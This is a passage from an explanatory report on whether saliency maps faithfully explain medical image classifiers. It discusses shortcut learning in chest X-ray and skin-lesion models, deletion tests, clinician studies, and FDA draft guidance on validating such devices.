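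Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. (This is the area under a different curve from the one in deletion tests.)

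A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 at the NIH alone. The combined figure was higher because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH ones (1.2 per cent). Ranking the combined X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, the model's AUC fell to 0.815. This was still slightly above its AUC at either training hospital, so most of the fall probably came from losing the hospital cue.

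To test whether the networks really exploited this cue, the researchers made five training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how much pneumonia each site contributed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two sites | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
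| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict pneumonia, the model did equally well everywhere. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model scored at the training sites, and its AUC in Indiana was lower in all four unbalanced cases. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but the overall pattern convincingly shows, without saliency maps, that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

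Zech and colleagues made heat maps from a separate network trained to recognise the hospital. The maps highlighted the image corners and a metal token that technicians place there to mark left and right. They suggest how a network could identify the hospital, but don't show what the pneumonia model used.

The maps also suggest that deletion would have worked badly on this shortcut. The researchers divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, and on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Covering the metal token would leave most of the other clues in place, so the redundancy is the same as in the ruler example but spread over dozens of regions.

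Another network identified which Mount Sinai department a portable X-ray came from, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers later looked through the images themselves and only then noticed that the emergency department's scanner stored its images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Reversed brightness affects every pixel, so there is no single region for a map to highlight or a tester to delete. The blurred backgrounds in the planted experiments may have been hard to detect for a similar reason.

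In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined explanations with other evidence to study classifiers that had seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they first tested the models on new datasets, where performance dropped. The drop suggested that the models relied on shortcuts but didn't show which ones, and a change in patients or equipment could also have contributed.

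The researchers then made saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. As the planted-tag experiments showed, a bright marker on a map doesn't prove that the model relies on it. The researchers therefore also transformed the X-rays with generative models and edited them by hand. Editing can settle whether the model relies on a feature, because researchers can change that feature alone and measure how the model responds. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' own department at the University of Washington, describes the models as ignoring clinically significant signs in favour of features such as text markers.

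DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at new hospitals isn't enough to catch models that rely on the wrong features, because a shortcut may work at those hospitals too. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It might then do well at any hospital that X-rays treated patients, but miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients don't have the tube yet.

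DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. The chest tube example shows why external data can't replace explanations. But in the COVID-19 study, the maps mainly helped identify possible shortcuts, and testing those required edited images. Requiring only explanations would leave out the step that confirms the shortcut.

### Generating images that change the model's answer

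A person can erase an arrow from an X-ray by hand, but can't easily give a mole a slightly different texture. Generative models can make such changes, producing counterfactual images, which are versions of a real image altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction.

*Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) uses images altered by a generative model to examine classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. Dermatologists identify the medically meaningful differences in the images. According to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), the aim was to find out how much the classifiers use factors that dermatologists consider clinically significant, and where the classifiers go wrong.

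An image generator can produce a pair of images that differ only in the mole's colour, which can show whether the colour mattered to the classifier. A saliency map can't show this. The generator can also change the lighting of the whole photograph, whereas a deletion test removes single regions and leaves black rectangles in their place.

Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar framework that uses an image generator called StylEx. The classifier does not change while the generator is being trained, so the generated images apply to the finished classifier. The researchers used the framework on classifiers for photographs of the eye, retinal images and chest X-rays, including one that could predict a patient's race from an X-ray.

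Counterfactual images can also be ambiguous, because a generator learns from data in which certain features occur together and may change them together. If it makes a mole's border more ragged and also adds a ruler, we can't tell from the pair of images which change raised the malignant score. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), for example, generated images of pneumonia also contained catheters. The researchers counted how many real X-rays with each diagnosis contained such signs of treatment. A high count shows that the shortcut is available in the data, but not whether a particular classifier uses it.

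Counterfactual images are also hard to check, because no true version exists to compare them with. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) therefore adds a shortcut, a black dot in the centre of 90 per cent of the X-rays of sick patients, so the researchers know which feature the generated images should reveal.

For a real classifier, the auditor can test the experts' interpretation with another edit. If dermatologists think the classifier responded to a darker mole, the auditor can darken only the mole in the original photograph and run the classifier again. If the score rises much less than it did for the full counterfactual image, the experts have missed something the model uses.

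## Do saliency maps work on medical images, and do they help clinicians?

Developers of medical classifiers often show a saliency map beside the diagnosis. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, gives the usual reason that viewers can then judge whether the output relates to the appropriate area of the image. This safeguard works only if the maps are faithful and doctors can use them to tell wrong diagnoses from right ones.

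### How well do the maps locate disease?

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection was for pneumothorax, in which air collects around a lung and makes it collapse, and it came with outlines of the affected area. The other was for pneumonia and came with boxes. The researchers trained classifiers for each condition and checked four properties of the maps:

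- Localisation: do the highlighted pixels fall inside the outline or box?
- Sensitivity to weights: does the map change when the network's weights are random?
- Repeatability: do two networks of the same design, trained separately, produce similar maps?
- Reproducibility: do networks of different designs produce similar maps?

They scored localisation by treating each pixel of a map as a guess about whether disease is present there. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is highlighted. Plotting precision against recall for every brightness cut-off gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect map.

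They set two standards for comparison. The lower one was the average of all the outlines in the training and validation data, which gives the same map for every patient. The higher one was a network trained on the outlines or boxes themselves.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best saliency method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
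| Average outline or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst saliency method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by adding whole regions of the image, beat the average outline. The other seven methods did no better than marking that same outline every time without looking at the patient's X-ray.

The next table shows which methods met the lower standard in each test. For sensitivity to weights, randomising the network had to change the map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. For the last two tests, the structural similarity between the maps had to be above 0.5.

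| Method | Localisation | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia only | Neither | Neither |
| GradCAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Pneumonia only |
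| Guided Backprop | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only | Neither |
| Guided GradCAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia only |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia only |

No method passed all four tests on either collection. XRAI located disease best, but its maps changed too little when the weights were randomized. Guided Backprop passed the weights test here, although it failed the original scrambling test in 2018. This may be because the new pass mark is easier to meet. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps of different patients are probably similar too, and a map doesn't have to change much to pass.

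The last two tests are less informative about faithfulness, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, in which case faithful maps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree but consider some agreement desirable.

If a hospital wants to know where the disease is, the researchers recommend using a network trained for localisation. This is good advice, but the box that network draws doesn't explain why a separate classifier gave its diagnosis.

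Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* (2022) describes a later study, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta, of seven saliency methods on 10 conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. The maps located the conditions less accurately than radiologists did. The study's dataset, CheXlocalize, contains radiologists' outlines of the findings and a second set of marks by other radiologists, used to measure how accurately people do the same task.

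*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used this dataset to test GradCAM on two networks. A map scored a hit when its brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Across 520 findings, the hit rate was 57.5 per cent for a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and 38.1 per cent for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8 per cent for radiologists.

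The results depended on the finding. On X-rays from the NIH, which also supplied the convolutional network's training data, its maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4 per cent of the time. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, they hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3 per cent of the time. The size of these findings probably accounts for part of the difference. GradCAM worked on a grid of 10 × 10 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels. An enlarged heart fills many cells, but a thickened lining can be thinner than one.

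### Why a map may miss the radiologist's outline

When a map misses the outline, the map may be unfaithful, or the classifier may rely on something outside the outline. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the classifier gives a 0.90 probability of pneumothorax. Erasing the tube lowers this to 0.30, while replacing the collapsed area with normal lung lowers it only to 0.85. A map that highlights only the tube doesn't overlap the outline of the pneumothorax, but it correctly shows the classifier's main evidence. Arun and colleagues note that their outlines may leave out chest tubes and signs that spread across the whole image, such as low lung volume.

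A map may also fail to highlight a disease because the classifier missed it. On the Stanford X-rays, the convolutional network's hit rate was 54.1 per cent for all outlined findings but 68.7 per cent for those it had detected. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) compares a self-explaining X-ray classifier with GradCAM and two of its variants, and includes false positives when it averages the overlap between map and outline. A false positive has no disease to outline, so its overlap is zero whatever the map shows, and the average depends partly on the classifier's accuracy.

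Good overlap can also mislead. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) note in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a heat map may cover a lesion because of the image's structure or the way the software prepared it.

### Deletion and insertion tests on medical images

Poolpol and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They deleted patches in four ways. The first two filled patches with "black" or "white", set 10 standard deviations below or above the mean brightness, outside the range of any scan in the test set. The third filled them with the lowest brightness in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using a patch, much like dropping its token.

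These are some of the deletion areas, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of GradCAM that doesn't average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights across its layers.

| Map | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
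| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM did slightly worse than a random map, and the other maps did barely better. All four areas are close to one third. A network that gave the same answer for every damaged scan would average exactly one third, because its three probabilities add up to 1 and the researchers average over the three classes. The black patches therefore seem to have broken the classifier within the first few steps, wherever they were placed.

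The researchers conclude that saliency maps perform much like random ones when pixels are replaced with a fixed intensity. This is true when the replacement is black, but white separates GradCAM from the random map fairly clearly, and the scan's minimum intensity does so almost as well as attention masking. Their claim that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement also needs qualifying. GradCAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places with all four replacements, and their scores never differed by more than 0.01, well within the margin of error. The classifier was right on only 57 per cent of the 116 test scans, so the results may not carry over to a more accurate one.

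In another of their comparisons, averaging the size of GradCAM's evidence over all three classes raised its deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random map's 0.512. A map can mark a lesion without separating evidence that it is malignant from evidence that it is benign, and such a map explains little about the diagnosis.

*GRAPE* (2026) ran the tests on 200 X-rays of patients with active tuberculosis, replacing deleted pixels with the mean colour and starting the insertion test from a blurred image. The areas under the deletion curves were above 0.92, which the paper attributes to the network's use of texture across the whole image. But if the test continued until every pixel was replaced, areas this large mean that the score stayed high even when most of the image was flat grey, with little texture left. The network may classify a grey image as tuberculosis,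 which a tester could check by reporting its score on a fully grey image.

A neutral replacement for deleted pixels is hard to find in medical images, because darkness, brightness and blur can all resemble disease. In a chest X-ray, a pneumothorax appears as a dark area without the fine markings of normal lung. A black patch over the lung could therefore raise the pneumothorax score, and so could blur, because it removes those markings. A white patch could look like fluid or pneumonia. In a breast MRI taken with a contrast agent, tumours often appear bright, so a white patch may add evidence of cancer.

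A black square covering part of a skin photograph might look like a dark mole. Blur looks more natural, but it smooths ragged borders. Blurring the ruler in the lesion photograph would fairly test whether the ruler matters. Blurring the mole, however, would make a suspicious border look harmless, so a drop in the malignant score wouldn't show how the classifier responds without information about the border.

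### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A map could still be useful if it looked different when the classifier was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested for this difference on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and the two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, so there were many errors to examine.

They measured a map's plausibility by its anatomical enrichment:

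E = (share of the map's total brightness inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60 per cent of the image and contains 90 per cent of the brightness, E is 1.5. An evenly spread map has an E of 1.

The researchers then calculated the chance that a correct flag had higher enrichment than a wrong one, and did the same for the network's confidence. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the convolutional network:

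| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Plausibility was useless at the first two sites and less informative than confidence at the third. For the transformer, it never scored above 0.54. Combining it with confidence didn't help. At the NIH, more concentrated maps (those with higher enrichment) were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so a combined warning system learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, high enrichment was a sign that the model was right, and the same system did worse than one that used confidence alone.

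In Hanoi, 56.6 per cent of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was more confident reduced this to 42.1 per cent, while keeping only the half with the most plausible saliency maps reduced it to 50.3 per cent.

The arithmetic of GradCAM helps to explain this. In the convolutional network, the class score z is a constant b plus a weighted average of the activations over the H × W cells of the last layer. If M(u, v) is the map's value at a cell before GradCAM removes the negative values, then:

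Σ M(u, v) = H × W × (z − b)

The map therefore spreads the class score over the image and does not separately measure whether the score is right. A confident false positive must have strong evidence somewhere, and that evidence was usually in the chest, as it was for a correct diagnosis.

Enrichment is a crude measure, however. A map that highlights the wrong lung scores as well as one that highlights the correct lung, though a radiologist would probably notice the difference. Chapagai and colleagues didn't run a reader study, so their results don't show what radiologists would do with the maps.

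### What happens when clinicians see explanations?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. *The Hospitalist* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone.

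Each participant reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six of the nine descriptions came with a prediction, some from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

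According to the summary on PSL hub (2023), a patient-safety site, the standard model's predictions and explanations together raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI, while the biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased predictions recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss. The explanations may have helped a little, but this recovery was not statistically significant.

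The participants assessed case descriptions, so doctors with real patients might behave differently. Jabbour doesn't reject explanations altogether, and told Michigan Medicine, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that much work remains to develop better explanation tools.

Later research has not found a clear benefit from saliency maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight of the studies it reviewed, or 15.7 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with SmoothGrad maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions and to 88.5 per cent with the maps, but the second increase was not significant. Because the maps came last, practice could account for some of that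 second increase. Arun and colleagues mention an earlier study of diabetic eye disease in which the maps added nothing to the benefit of the predictions.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Its participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, before and after seeing the model's answer. When the model was wrong, their average confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without. Useful explanations should produce this pattern, but the standard errors were large, and wrong predictions still misled people in both groups.

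Clinicians' opinions of the maps vary. One of the eight studies that the review rated highly, a survey of 97 clinicians, found that they trusted GradCAM and thought it easy to understand. Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) gave saliency maps the lowest average rating of the explanations they saw. One said the map shows where the AI is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others objected that the maps emphasised the most obvious anatomy and neglected the neighbouring areas, where surgery is most dangerous.

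High ratings from clinicians would not prove that a saliency method locates disease well. Eye specialists rated Guided Backprop highly in a study cited by Arun and colleagues, who found in their own tests that its maps located disease no better than the average outline did.

### Should medicine require explanations?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations cannot justify decisions about individual patients, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation. A saliency map shows only where the evidence lies, so the doctor has to guess what the classifier found there, and will probably assume it was the sign a doctor would have used.

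In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) argue against requiring explanations that software produces after the fact. The black box still makes the decision, so the explanation is a rationalisation that may have little to do with it. According to HealthExec, they call the result "ersatz understanding" because users believe they understand the model better when they don't.

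Validation can also find dangerous faults unrelated to where in the image the evidence lies. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42.4 per cent of cases of oedema, or fluid in the lungs, at the NIH but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford. It still gave patients with oedema higher scores than most other patients, but the cut-off chosen at the NIH was far too high for Stanford. Counting errors on local X-rays reveals this problem, which a heat map would not have shown, and a new cut-off could largely fix it.

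Defenders of explanations, such as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, 2025), accept that the methods need scrutiny but think medicine still needs them. Perhaps their best argument is that validation measures how often a model is wrong without showing why. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of death. The model could pass validation at any hospital where priests visit the dying, and then fail if visiting habits changed. Someone could foresee this failure if they knew the model used priests' visits, but not from the error rate alone.

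Explanations can also help developers trace the causes of errors found during validation. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) recommends comparing the most important features in correct and incorrect predictions. If rulers were prominent in the lesion classifier's false alarms but rare in its correct answers, its developers would have reason to investigate whether rulers caused the errors.

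Another argument for explanations is that doctors owe patients a way to contest their results. Suppose a clinic tells a woman that her mole is probably malignant and that the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time. That figure is an average over other patients, so she can't use it to dispute her own result. If she learns that the ruler in the photograph produced the score, she and her doctor have a specific reason to ask for a new photograph or a second opinion.

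The argument requires a faithful explanation, because an unfaithful one would lead her to contest the wrong thing. A heat map also might not meet the duty. Ploug and Holm (2025) contend in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

The evidence supports the critics' view that a saliency map should not reassure a doctor about an individual patient. The maps did not reliably identify errors, and in controlled studies they gave little or no protection against them. The defenders have a stronger case when experts use explanations to audit a model before anyone relies on it, because the experts can examine many cases and confirm a suspected fault by editing images, as researchers did with the COVID-19 classifiers.

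Arun and colleagues also raise the option of building models that are interpretable from the start, an idea they credit to Cynthia Rudin. Such models would not need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful, but they don't always work yet. *MedicalPatchNet* tested two existing interpretable designs on 14 chest X-ray labels. One stayed close to chance, and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few labels.

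## What do medical device regulators require?

American and European rules don't require a deletion score, and a developer with an excellent one would still have most of the work to do before selling the lesion classifier. Regulators mainly want evidence that a device works on the patients it is meant for and that its users understand its output. A heat map is optional, but the American regulator advises developers who include one to check that it doesn't mislead people.

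### When is a classifier a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress excluded some decision-support software from that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act. To be excluded, the software must, among other things, let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

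A good explanation can help keep some software outside FDA regulation, but not the lesion classifier, because the exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. The exclusion and its limits are set by law. The FDA also issued final guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, which is advisory. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the guidance as continuing to separate device from non-device functions.

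The FDA divides devices into three classes by risk, and there are three main routes to the market:

| Route | Typical device | What the developer has to show | Plan for monitoring after sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Moderate risk, with a comparable device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | Generally not required |
| De Novo request | Low or moderate risk, but new in kind | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | FDA may require one for that type of device |
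| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, backed by clinical evidence | May be a condition of approval |

The Congressional Research Service reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which came through the 510(k) route. A 510(k) compares the new device with an older one on intended use, technology and performance testing. The older device does not have to use AI, as long as the new one has the same intended use and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

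### What the FDA asks of an explanation

The FDA's main advice on what to submit is a draft guidance from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It doesn't name the deletion or insertion test, or any other measure of an explanation's quality. Appendix B says that explainability tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in it, but that they "could also significantly mislead users" unless developers design them well and validate them for the intended users. The draft therefore advises developers to validate them "through appropriate testing", but doesn't specify which tests are appropriate.

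The reference to intended users suggests a study of whether the clinicians who will read the map interpret it as the developer intended. Such a study might not detect that a map is unfaithful. A deletion test could, but it can't show how a dermatologist would interpret a faithful map.

A careful developer would submit both kinds of evidence. The faithfulness evidence should include the reason for choosing the baseline, the score of a random map for comparison, and the classifier's response to photographs with the ruler edited out. This goes beyond the text of the draft, but it is a sensible reading of "appropriate testing".

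Including a heat map also adds to the documentation. In its draft guidance, the FDA recommends describing any display that users can switch on or off, such as a heat map, and how it might affect their decisions. It also recommends explaining any visualisation that adds context to the output in the labelling, which includes the user manual. A developer can avoid this extra documentation by leaving the heat map out, because the draft contains no recommendation to explain each individual result.

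The guidance does ask for transparency, by which it means clear communication about a device's design and performance. A label that gives the classifier's error rate on darker skin would count, even though it doesn't explain why the classifier called a particular mole malignant. Appendix D says it may not be feasible to explain a deep neural network so that a user completely understands the basis of its recommendations. In that case, the guidance recommends testing whether people can interpret and apply the output safely. This is close to the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who would rely on thorough validation.

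The FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. So a developer who knows that rulers cause false alarms can't count on a warning in the manual to solve the problem.

### Test data for the lesion classifier

The FDA's draft uses the same example of a shortcut as this report. The FDA notes that confounding may occur when all the diseased cases include a ruler, as in clinical photographs of melanoma. If the test photographs share this fault, the classifier's mistakes will be particularly hard to find.

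In device regulation, "validation" means objective evidence that a finished device meets the requirements for its intended use. Machine-learning engineers often use the word for the stage at which they tune a model and choose between versions. Accuracy on the photographs used for tuning is therefore a development result, and the developer needs new photographs for validation in the regulatory sense.

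The people who build the model should not have access to those photographs, which should generally come from sites other than those used for training. The FDA generally considers a single site inadequate and says that at least three geographically diverse American sites, for example, may be appropriate. If the developer trained the classifier on photographs from two university clinics, the test photographs could come from three other sites, including a community practice with different cameras and patients.

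DeGrave and colleagues warned that a shortcut may also work at new sites. The developer should therefore count the photographs with rulers at each site and, if necessary, collect more without them.

The draft also recommends analysing subgroups, and its list includes relevant confounding factors. This gives the developer a natural place to report results with and without a ruler. The test might produce these invented figures:

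| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles classified as benign |
|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Without a ruler | 154 of 200 (77%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| All | 344 of 400 (86%) | 690 of 800 (86%) |

The rows above the bottom one suggest that a ruler in the photograph makes the classifier more likely to answer "malignant", although the bottom row looks good. Finding this didn't require a saliency map. The table doesn't prove that the ruler is responsible, since doctors may measure the more advanced melanomas, which are also easier to recognise. Running the classifier again on the same photographs with the ruler removed would help to show whether it is.

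Other subgroups in the draft include those defined by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. The groups need not be large enough for a formal statistical test unless the developer makes a specific claim about one of them. This is a significant weakness for rare groups. The FDA illustrates its advice with a hypothetical study of 25,000 patients, in which the smallest racial group makes up 0.3 per cent, or 75 people. If a fifth of them have the disease, as in the study overall, the group's sensitivity (the share of cases detected) is calculated from only 15 patients, and one more missed case lowers it by nearly 7 percentage points.

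### Setting the pass mark in advance

The developer should write the study protocol and the statistical plan before the test begins, and shouldn't adjust the model in response to the results. The plan sets a pass mark. The FDA generally doesn't accept a single figure such as "86 per cent sensitivity" as the basis for the main analysis, so the developer has to account for chance, usually with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

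Suppose the plan requires the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 80 per cent. Detecting 344 of 400 melanomas gives an interval of roughly 82 to 89 per cent, so the classifier passes. Detecting 86 of 100 gives the same sensitivity but a wider interval, roughly 78 to 91 per cent, so it fails. The classifier passes in the larger study even though it found only 77 per cent of the melanomas photographed without a ruler. A developer who suspects a shortcut, such as the ruler, should set a separate pass mark for photographs without it.

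The calculation also has to account for repeated photographs of the same patient. If 400 melanoma photographs came from 150 people, treating them as 400 independent cases would make the interval too narrow. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of patients, keeps each patient's photographs together, and measures how much the result varies.

It would also make sense to fix the plan for explanation tests in advance, including the baseline and step size, but the draft does not specifically recommend this for explanation metrics.

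### Rejected and repeated photographs

Many skin apps reject photographs that are too dark or blurred, which can inflate their measured accuracy. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. One rejects more photographs, including some that are of good quality but difficult to diagnose, so it appears more accurate.

The recommended check is to report how many cases the filter rejects and assume the model would have got them all wrong. If an app rejects 40 of 400 melanoma photographs and detects melanoma in 324 of the remaining 360, its sensitivity appears to be 90 per cent. In the worst case, with all 40 rejected photographs counted as misses, it is 81 per cent (324 of 400).

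A phone-based classifier may also give different answers for two photographs of the same mole. The draft mentions skin-lesion analysers as devices for which small changes in angle, light or random noise could matter. A precision study measures this variation. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated measurements by the same person with the same device, and reproducibility is the agreement when conditions change, for example with another operator or phone. Although the FDA does not ask for it, the developer could measure the heat map in the same way, because a map that moves from the mole to the ruler between two nearly identical photographs is hard to rely on.

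### Testing the clinician and the classifier together

A classifier's standalone accuracy may be the most important result if it makes decisions largely on its own, but when it assists a doctor, the doctor's accuracy matters more. For software that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the FDA says the main evidence typically comes from a reader study, which compares the clinicians' performance with and without the device.

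To isolate the effect of the heat map, such a study would need a third condition, with the prediction but no map, as in the neurosurgeons' study described earlier. The draft doesn't call for this comparison, but it would give the most direct evidence of whether the map helps.

The developer should also consider usability, which covers whether people can find, understand and apply the information they need. Full human-factors validation applies when a user's mistake on a task could cause serious harm, such as a doctor misreading the classifier's output and sending a patient with melanoma home. A validation test could show dermatologists a heat map and ask what the bright area means. Someone who answers "this is where the cancer is" has misunderstood the map, which shows only which pixels affected the score.

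According to the FDA, users are more likely to make mistakes of interpretation when they have little training, when they must act urgently, or when the model has no evident biological mechanism. A patient version of the app would therefore need more testing than one for dermatologists, even if both used the same network. The patient version should also come with instructions that patients can understand.

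### After the classifier goes on sale

A classifier can become less accurate after its release, for example because a new phone processes colours differently or a clinic starts to see older patients. A monitoring plan should explain how the developer will detect such changes, find their causes, correct them and tell users. In the FDA's imaginary submission, the software recalculates its performance every six months and alerts the hospital and the developer if it falls outside the expected range. For the lesion classifier, this calculation would need biopsy results or follow-up visits, since the photographs alone don't reveal the diagnosis.

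The developer might retrain the network if its accuracy falls. Since 2022, American law has allowed developers to include a predetermined change control plan in their application. According to the Congressional Research Service, certain changes that follow such a plan don't require a new submission. But retraining changes the weights, so the old deletion scores may no longer describe the model that clinicians are using. A sensible plan would include repeating the explanation tests as well as the accuracy tests.

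### How much of this is binding?

The specific suggestions in the FDA document, including three test sites and the validation of heat maps, are not legal requirements. The FDA states that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that developers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. It also issued this document only for comment, with a note on every page against implementing it.

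The law requires devices of this kind to be authorised before sale and labelled with adequate directions for use. Manufacturers must have a quality system that controls design and risk, and must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Reviewers may ask for more information before authorising a device, so developers who ignore the draft should expect to explain what evidence they offer instead.

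The draft still appears to be unfinished. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts its completion on the B-list, the second of the FDA device centre's two priority lists. The centre publishes documents on that list "as resources permit", according to the FDA's companion page, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026 with no sign of a final version. Two days later, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was a priority for the following year. That could refer to this draft, although the FDA has other AI guidance to write.

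The device centre aims to act on 80 per cent of its drafts within three years after comments close, and on all of them within five. Acting on a draft can mean finalising it, withdrawing it or reopening the comments. Comments on this draft closed around April 2025, so it could remain a draft until 2028 without the centre missing its three-year target.

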